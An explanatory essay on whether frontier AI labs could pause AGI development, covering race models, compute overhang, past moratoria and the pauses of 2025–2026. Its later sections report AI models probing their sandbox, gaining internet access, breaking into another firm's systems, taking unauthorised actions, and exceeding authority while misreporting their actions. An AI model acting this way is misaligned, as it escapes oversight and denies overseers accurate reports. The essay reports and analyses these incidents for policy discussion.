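# Could AI labs halt progress toward AGI, and why does it matter for policy that progress has not stopped?

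## What it would mean for the labs to stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions differ, mainly over how much work counts as "most", and people sometimes disagree about how near AGI is only because they define it differently. A handful of companies are trying to build it. They are known as frontier labs because the models they train are among the most capable of the day. During 2026 the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said publicly that the industry needed to pace itself. Their statements raised the questions of whether the companies could stop if they decided to, and what rules would make sense for governments if, as many informed people believe, progress has not slowed.

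Neither question has a single answer, since "stopping" can mean anything from holding back a product launch to shutting down AI training worldwide.

### How a lab makes a model

The main US frontier labs at the end of 2026 are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The blogger thezvi has these five in mind when he asks, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which companies would game a safety rule. China also has capable developers. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan piece hostile to the labs' campaign for regulation, puts that model 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, though a single index is thin evidence of how close the two are.

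Labs develop a new model in stages. The first is pretraining, a long and costly run in which the model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting text. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), which Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes as trial and error, with rewards for passing various tests. The lab then has to test the model, because nobody can tell from its design what it can do. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says developers largely grow modern AI and do not design it in the traditional sense. After testing, staff start to use the model inside the company, and the public gets it later, if at all. In practice the stages overlap, and a lab usually has several models in development at once.

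A lab can stop any one of these stages and leave the others running. Anthropic did roughly that in the autumn of 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report of 30 November, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successors. What each kind of stop achieves depends on what it leaves running:

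| What the lab stops | What can still advance |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing models, through more RL and better tools |
| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining of the next model, and research that uses finished ones |
| Testing | Training; also internal use and release, unless the lab makes them wait for test results |
| Internal use | Training, with people and older models doing the research |
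| Release | Everything inside the company |

A halt in releases is the easiest kind of stop for outsiders to see, but they learn the least from it. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale. Some staff want future frontier models kept for internal use only, while others want the companies to train no new ones. Her sources are anonymous and many of them are worried, so "far more powerful" deserves some caution. But the companies do not dispute that their unreleased models are more powerful, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anyone who judged progress by launches alone could think a lab was idle during the months when its best model improved the most.

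### What progress is made of

An unreleased model can still speed up AI development because it can work on the next model. Progress depends on compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run models), algorithms, data, and researchers. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on how fast AI might advance, groups better algorithms, data and tools together as "software progress" and credits them with about half of all progress over the preceding five years, though it presents that figure as a guess.

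A lab has the least control over compute. It buys or rents chips that other firms make and runs them on power that other firms supply. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Anthropic's staff named chip fabrication, the supply chain and the expansion of the power grid among the likely constraints on AI progress. A lab can leave its chips idle or use them for safety research, but it cannot close the chip factories, and a competitor may well buy the chips it does not order.

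Algorithms are easier to hold back, up to a point. A lab chooses which experiments to run and can keep the results secret, but people elsewhere often find the same method, and nobody can recall a method after publication. A lab can also guard its own data and training tasks, but once customers can query a model, a rival can train on its answers. This is called distillation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants measures against its unauthorised use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Stopping releases therefore does little to slow the lab itself, but it may slow the companies that copy it.

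A lab can also give its researchers other work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to security and alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend). But a lab cannot stop researchers from resigning and doing their old work elsewhere. It decides how it uses each of the four inputs, but has little say over how much of them others can get.

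### Recursive self-improvement

Labs now get some of their research labour by spending on compute, as well as by hiring. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Both figures come from the companies, and neither days of work nor lines of code measure research progress very well.

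Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. This loop accelerates if each generation adds more research ability than the next one requires. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists factors that might hold it back, including diminishing returns, the need to retrain models from scratch and the cost of experiments. It treats none of them as decisive, and suggests that software progress might become roughly ten times faster once AI could do all AI research.

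People use "RSI" to mean either AI that speeds up human-led research or, in its full form, models that build their successors with no human involvement. This makes the public statements look more contradictory than they are. Dario Amodei meant the first when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry and that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. OpenAI says that full RSI "is not happening today", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise states that "we are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable.

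This would be a reason to slow down because people need time to check a model, and the loop could leave them less and less of it. If each model helps to build the next before anyone has studied it properly, a fault in its aims could pass unnoticed to its successor. Anthropic warns that full RSI might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. According to Tom's Hardware, it also expects that human engineers would then be pushed into oversight and verification, and that progress would depend almost entirely on available compute, which is the input a lab controls least.

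### Halting, pausing and pacing

A halt ends the training of more capable models, with no date set for resuming. A pause temporarily stops some or all training, testing or release. Amodei asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. He says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes is far too small. He compares AI development to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, while Häggström wants the car to stop. When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Häggström revised his figure for Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

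Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once RSI takes off. At 14 days per generation, Anthropic's waits would delay progress by at most 84 days in total, since people and older models can continue the research during each wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days as a general rule, which over six generations would mean a delay of at most 360 to 540 days. He has also written that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The rule he wants for everyone might therefore provide close to the low end of the time he says would help, while the rule his company has adopted would provide less than three months. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

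OpenAI's proposal fits none of the three terms neatly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they also propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Labs would continue up to a threshold and pass it only after showing that they had enough safeguards. This amounts to pacing while the safeguards keep up and a halt if they do not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

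Press coverage often blurs these differences. When Anthropic published its essay on RSI in June, Fortune described the company as urging an industry-wide pause. Quartz (2026) reported a narrower request for a mechanism that would give the world the option to slow down or temporarily pause, an option that a company can want without ever using.

### Who would have to stop

It also matters whether one lab stops alone, all the leading US labs stop together, or every capable developer in the world stops. Amodei's September plan has a step that roughly corresponds to each case: a commitment Anthropic makes alone, coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

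A lab can stop alone without anyone's agreement, but it should expect its rivals to gain on it. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A joint stop by the US labs would remove much of that disadvantage, though Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Everyone else could still carry on, as Anthropic pointed out in June when it said that without a coordinated global slowdown, a variety of actors would continue developing the technology "at breakneck speed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A worldwide stop would address that, but governments would need some way to verify it.

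Many disagreements about stopping are about scope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi reads this as an objection to a pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The request is fair because Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if every country took part.

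### Three claims that people run together

"They'll never stop" can express at least three beliefs. One is that progress has not slowed, which measurements can confirm or refute. Another is a prediction that no lab will choose to stop. The strongest is that no one could stop progress, neither the labs acting together nor any government.

People sometimes confuse the claim that labs will not stop with the claim that they cannot. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause is "literally impossible" because Elon Musk "would never slow down". That is a reason to doubt that Musk will choose to stop, but it does not show that a government could not compel him. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came closer to calling a halt impossible in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. They wrote that stopping would take "something like a global surveillance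 regime" and that even this might not work, but they called it risky and difficult, not impossible.

Lab leaders have made public promises that count against the prediction that no lab will stop now. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", and Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such promises are easy to make until a lab has to act on them. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, says that Anthropic wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". He may be right, but his complaint is about Anthropic's intentions, and a company that does not intend to stop may still be able to.

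Steady progress also doesn't show that nobody could stop it. If a car has held 90 km/h for an hour, its speed doesn't show whether the brakes work, because the driver may not have touched them. For AI, the relevant evidence comes from cases in which a company or a government tried to slow a technology down.

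## When competitors stop: race models and past moratoria

A lab considering stopping has to guess what its competitors will do in the meantime. Researchers modelled this problem years before any lab had much AGI work to halt, and governments and scientists have faced versions of it with nuclear tests and risky biological research.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0.

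A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. So a team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals or dislikes them more.

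If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own at least Δ lower. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up gains from undercutting only if s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

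Armstrong and colleagues also work out the case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

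The inputs are invented, so only the direction of change means anything. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, with an exception when teams know only their own capability and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a crowded field. (At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.)

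Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Frontier labs are nearer the right-hand column because they publish benchmark scores and study each other's releases, though they know less about each other's unreleased models.

No team in the model can decline to build, so the model can't show whether a halt would last. It does show why a lab with a narrow lead would be reluctant to give up any of that lead to be more cautious, and why Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers, joint projects and trust between teams as remedies.

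### When holding back is rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when a company would hold back if it expected others to do the same. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their set-up, two companies each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. For either company, let *a* be the payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects against a cooperator, and *d* when both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

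p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The five conditions for cooperation follow from this inequality. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other more (higher *p*), gain more from mutual cooperation (higher *a*), lose less when a rival fails to reciprocate (higher *b*), gain less by exploiting a cooperator (lower *c*), and expect a worse result if everyone defects (lower *d*).

In a made-up example with a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, a company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Raising *b*, the payoff for cooperating alone, to 2 lowers that threshold to one-half. But if *c*, the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates, rises from 8 to 12 in the original example, the company should defect however much it trusts the other, because defecting yields more even when the other is certain to cooperate. Close competition pushes the payoffs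 in that direction because, as Askell and colleagues point out, two labs that are nearly level each have more to gain by defecting.

Calls for companies to be more open are mostly compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is two months behind is a reason to hurry, whereas learning that it really has stopped a training run is a reason to trust it. A lab that wants others to join a pause would do best to prove that it has paused and say little about its capabilities, although in practice the same inspection might reveal both.

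Cooperation in this paper means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on research. A pause requires more than that and exposes a company to larger losses if its rivals carry on. Askell and colleagues also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not hold for AI. If latecomers do about as well as pioneers, a lab has less reason to rush.

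Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts adds the option of not building. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a simplest arms race, in which a side loses 1 unit by building and takes the other's 10 units if it builds alone. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace next supposes that building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, whether one side builds or both. A side that builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, so it prefers to hold off as long as the other does. If the other side builds, it should build too, because it expects to lose 6 units by building and 10 by holding off.

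Under Grace's payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other side does if the probability of doom is below 45%, and the worse choice if it is above 90%. In between, each side wants to copy the other. Grace stresses that she made up the stakes, so these thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates of the real ones. But they show how two labs could have different incentives over the same technology if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 60%. If the more worried lab stopped, it couldn't rely on its rival to do the same.

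### How much delay a pause buys

If the leading lab pauses for d months and the next lab is g months behind, the pause delays the frontier (the best capability anyone has reached) by the smaller of d and g. The leader reaches each new level d months late, the follower reaches it g months after the leader would have without the pause, and the frontier advances when the first of them gets there.

Take a gap of three months, purely as an illustration:

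- **The leader pauses for six weeks.** The frontier moves six weeks late. The leader is still ahead afterwards, but by only about six weeks.
- **The leader halts indefinitely.** The frontier stands still for three months, until the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped. It then advances again, permanently three months behind its old schedule.
- **A lab that isn't in the lead pauses, for any length of time.** The frontier isn't delayed at all.

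Each pause uses up part of a lab's lead over its competitors. Two six-week pauses would use up a three-month lead, and a third would not delay progress any further. If Anthropic's 14-day waits stopped its research completely, six of them would leave about a week of such a lead.

For a joint pause, g is the lag of the most advanced developer outside the agreement. The longer waits that Amodei recommends for everyone could delay the frontier by their full combined length only if every non-participant were at least that far behind. The delay from such a rule depends much more on who signs it than on how long each wait is.

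A pause by a lagging lab may still do some good. In the race model, it widens the leader's margin and lets the leader be more careful. A pause by the leader brings the two labs closer together, so it has the opposite effect once it ends.

The formula assumes that followers keep their pace. They might slow down if they had been copying the leader's methods or training on its models' answers, in which case the delay would exceed g. They might also speed up by hiring the leader's frustrated staff or renting the chips it leaves idle. The time lost, d, can be shorter than the pause itself if the lab stops only one stage of its work. The formula also assumes that the paused lab doesn't catch up to where it would have been, and much of the argument about pausing is about this assumption.

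### The compute overhang objection

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate after a pause, so the pause delays progress by exactly its own length. In the other, a lab returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as it is allowed to train large models again. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

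A compute overhang is the unused compute that makes such a return possible. (The term has an older sense too. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* it means having plenty of hardware ready by the time anyone writes the software for powerful AI.)

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Nora Belrose, 2023), the best-known case against a pause on these grounds, argues that most proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. The computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities might jump, leaving researchers little time to find and correct faults in the new models.

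She expects the pause to end suddenly because countries outside it would catch up and create political pressure to drop it. She also thinks alignment researchers learn mainly by experimenting on capable models, so they would learn little during the pause.

How serious this problem is depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At Belrose's rate, better chips would provide about 2.3 times as much compute after three years, 32% more after one year, and 3% more after six weeks. The objection is therefore serious for a long moratorium that ends abruptly, but weak for a delay of weeks.

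Estimates that include more than chips can be far larger. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, estimates a 32,000-fold jump after three years. The commenter multiplies a 64-fold gain from chips, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an 8-fold rise in spending. The chip figure, extrapolated from the speed-up between two generations of graphics card, is nearly 30 times what Belrose's trend would give.

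The essay replies that a pause would also reduce demand for everything that drives progress. Chip makers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field, so the backlog would be smaller than a straight extrapolation suggests. Other commenters answer that a realistic pause would only cap the largest training runs, leaving companies free to improve their algorithms and buy chips for running existing models. They seem right about a narrow cap, but the essay's argument works better for a broad and lengthy halt, which investors could not wait out.

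AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid return to trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963. It then rose sharply within two years once builders could fit jet engines, which had improved in the meantime for use in aircraft, though it didn't quite regain its old trend.

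AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and that money and talent gradually leave the field while it lasts. This is a good reason not to treat overhang as the default, but it isn't strong evidence that overhang can't happen, because few of the banned technologies had an input as important as compute is to AI, and few of the bans were later fully reversed.

Leicht, replying to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, doubts that AI's present financial and corporate structure would survive a long pause. If he is right, a surge afterwards is less likely, but stopping would also harm the labs much more.

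Critics sometimes warn both that a pause would forfeit the leader's advantage and that progress would quickly rebound afterward, but these warnings are in tension. Stein-Perlman notes that the same unknown determines how large an overhang could be and whether a leader loses its lead by pausing. Progress would surge after a pause only if the lab could catch up, and a lab that can catch up fully loses little by pausing.

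### Three moratoria

Three past moratoria provide a rough test of the conditions for cooperation. They differ in who stopped and how much others could check compliance.

**Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976**

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The committee was mainly worried about bacteria that gained antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and bacteria carrying DNA from tumour viruses. Its request was voluntary and covered only some types of recombinant DNA experiments, although AI Impacts describes a temporary ban on all of them.

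Nobody inspected laboratories, but biologists could learn a good deal about one another's work because the field was small, scientists had to publish to get credit, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the American research. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the research could resume with containment matched to the risk. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

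The moratorium held until scientists had rules to replace it. It met several of the conditions: the participants trusted each other, lost little by waiting months, and had no product to sell yet. Commercial interest soon made restraint harder. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

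**Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing by early November 1958, without a treaty, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, partly by sampling fallout. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the three countries never agreed on inspections. France stayed outside the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

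The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed two weeks later. Soviet scientists set off more than fifty devices in just over two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. They had almost certainly prepared while the moratorium was still in force. Weapons design had continued during the test ban, and the result was a burst of testing similar to the burst of AI progress that people fear from a compute overhang.

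Given how little the parties trusted each other, it is perhaps more surprising that they stopped testing for almost three years. Each could detect most violations and respond within weeks, so it had less to lose by being the last to resume. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could monitor compliance from afar, but not underground.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH later exempted some projects, and the pause ended in 2017. Officials could check proposals and progress reports for government-funded work, but they could not check privately funded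 or foreign laboratories in the same way, and the pause did not apply to those laboratories.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals individually. The pause was more a funder withholding money than competitors cooperating. It didn't require laboratories to trust each other, but it covered only research that relied on that funding. The delay formula implies that laboratories elsewhere could narrow the gap in the meantime.

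AI labs lack some of what made these pauses workable. The NIH could use its budget, but no single public agency funds the frontier labs, so a government would have to use legal powers. A training run leaves no fallout for a rival to detect, although it does need a large data centre. Labs also keep many of their results secret, while a biologist in 1974 gained little from an unpublished result. An AI pause would be easier in one respect, because only a few companies can train frontier models, whereas many laboratories could splice genes.

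*We're not ready*, another essay on pausing AI, warns that loose regulation could work as an "honor system", in which the people most concerned about risk drop out of AI development and the less concerned race ahead. If this happened under a voluntary pause with weak checks, careful labs would keep getting the payoff *b* in the cooperation model. The three moratoria don't really show whether this would happen in a profitable industry, since none of them involved large companies giving up revenue from a product they were already selling.

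### Was restraint ever realistic?

Some people think these questions are irrelevant because a valuable technology will always get built. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, titled one of its essays "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this view as determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Both sides have companies to promote, so it helps to check their claims against what has happened to other technologies.

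Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without any explicit agreement, countries have also largely refrained from genetically modifying humans, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly assume.

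*Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), adds examples from military and state projects. Governments started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb never got past the design stage. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many of them need much more analysis.

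He also thinks historians and the public underestimate how often states have shown restraint, because people remember the weapons states built better than the ones they decided against, and later assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

That bias is real, but a long list can mislead in the other direction. Some projects on it died because they cost too much or worked badly, and Maas grants that the motives are often hard to separate. He includes electric cars, which he says lost ground after the 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Limited batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. The failure of a technology that too few people wanted to buy is weak evidence of whether companies would give up one in high demand.

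The cases refute the claim that people always build what they can profitably build, but they don't show that anyone would stop AGI. Maas himself lists features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He considers these absent or weaker in AI. Labs can sell each new model long before they reach AGI, and the revenue helps pay for the next one.

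Grace argues that stopping may not require a treaty. If building dangerous AI would destroy its builder, a rational company has no reason to build it, so spreading accurate information might be enough. This works only if companies come to believe that the danger applies to them. Amodei, for one, believes that labs can build powerful AI safely, and a company that shares his view will expect to gain from building it.

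## What happened when labs paused

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

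No leading lab agreed to the pause. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said it wasn't clear to him how a pause could work without governments, and by May Google was training the first Gemini model. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and xAI released its first model in November.

OpenAI's response is harder to classify. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, OpenAI may have done much of what the signatories asked without agreeing to it, while it kept improving and selling GPT-4. Labs often go months between their largest training runs, and such a gap looks like a pause from outside. An observer can't tell the two apart without knowing what the lab would otherwise have done.

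A month before the letter, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI development forever, which doesn't really answer a request for a six-month pause. Altman and colleagues came closer to an answer in May 2023, when they suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. The idea that Amodei now calls pacing is therefore at least three years old, and OpenAI's leaders suggested it as a joint effort by the whole industry.

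### A promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now reserves the right to continue if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and it publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

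Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In the cooperation model, this means Anthropic had decided that *b*, the payoff for holding back alone, was too low.

This argument is partly right, since a lab without a lead can't delay the frontier by stopping. But the old pledge was also meant to keep Anthropic from training a model it couldn't keep safe, and that danger is the same whether or not the company is in the lead.

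Anthropic paused parts of its work twice in the next nine months, so it evidently didn't need the pledge in order to pause. But outsiders lost the ability to argue that Anthropic had met its own pledge's conditions for a pause and had to stop. Since February, Anthropic has had much more room to decide case by case.

### The pauses of 2025 and 2026

These are the main stops that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced on safety or security grounds:

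| Lab | Dates | What stopped | What went on | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July to August 2025 | Release of an open-weight model | Everything else, including GPT-5 | More safety tests | Release on 5 August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Disclosed July 2026 | Unrestricted internal use of a new long-running model | Work on other models | The model looked for ways around its limits | OpenAI addressed the problems and drew lessons for later releases |
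| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August 2026 | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | A security incident and rising cyber capability | RL resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August 2026 | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Need for more evidence of alignment | OpenAI restarted the run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August 2026 | External cyber evaluations, riskier RL environments, new product features | Other training | Unauthorised actions by models during tests | Teams return once they meet security criteria |
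| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security testing with AI agents | A research model gained internet access | Training resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI | 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | No new release date |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | Stronger security and alignment | Still in force in early December |
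| Anthropic | Announced 30 November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | Better detection of misuse | Still in force in early December |

The 2025 case was a short product delay. Altman announced that OpenAI would delay the release of a model indefinitely. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report, relays his explanation that the company could not recall a model's weights once it had published them. OpenAI released the model 25 days after the announcement.

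The cases of 2026 are more interesting because most of them reached into training or internal use.

### OpenAI's summer and autumn

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that could work towards a goal for a long time. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed test environment), they stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The same persistence made it useful for research. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it devised a new way of lowering the learning rate that significantly improved the result. By restricting the model, OpenAI gave up some research help.

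OpenAI stopped much more after its agents broke into another AI firm's systems that month. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the sequence. The company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. RL on its latest models for release stopped for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved.

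Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and customer products continued during this time. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

Some of the new safeguards could cause more delay in the long run than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run trained models on the workloads it covers, though it says the figure varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% increase leaves about a sixth less compute for the work itself for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI also says that the tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

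OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. It may have planned an earlier launch, but it has published no schedule to measure a delay against.

The next stop came less than three weeks later, after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI had said in August that when its system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule the alarm out within 30 minutes. If this alarm was of that kind, staff took about five times as long as they should have. A single training run may be the simplest thing a lab ever has to stop, and OpenAI didn't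 stop this one promptly.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Several outlets treated the pause as open-ended because OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. But the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a 23 October statement in which the company said it had resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

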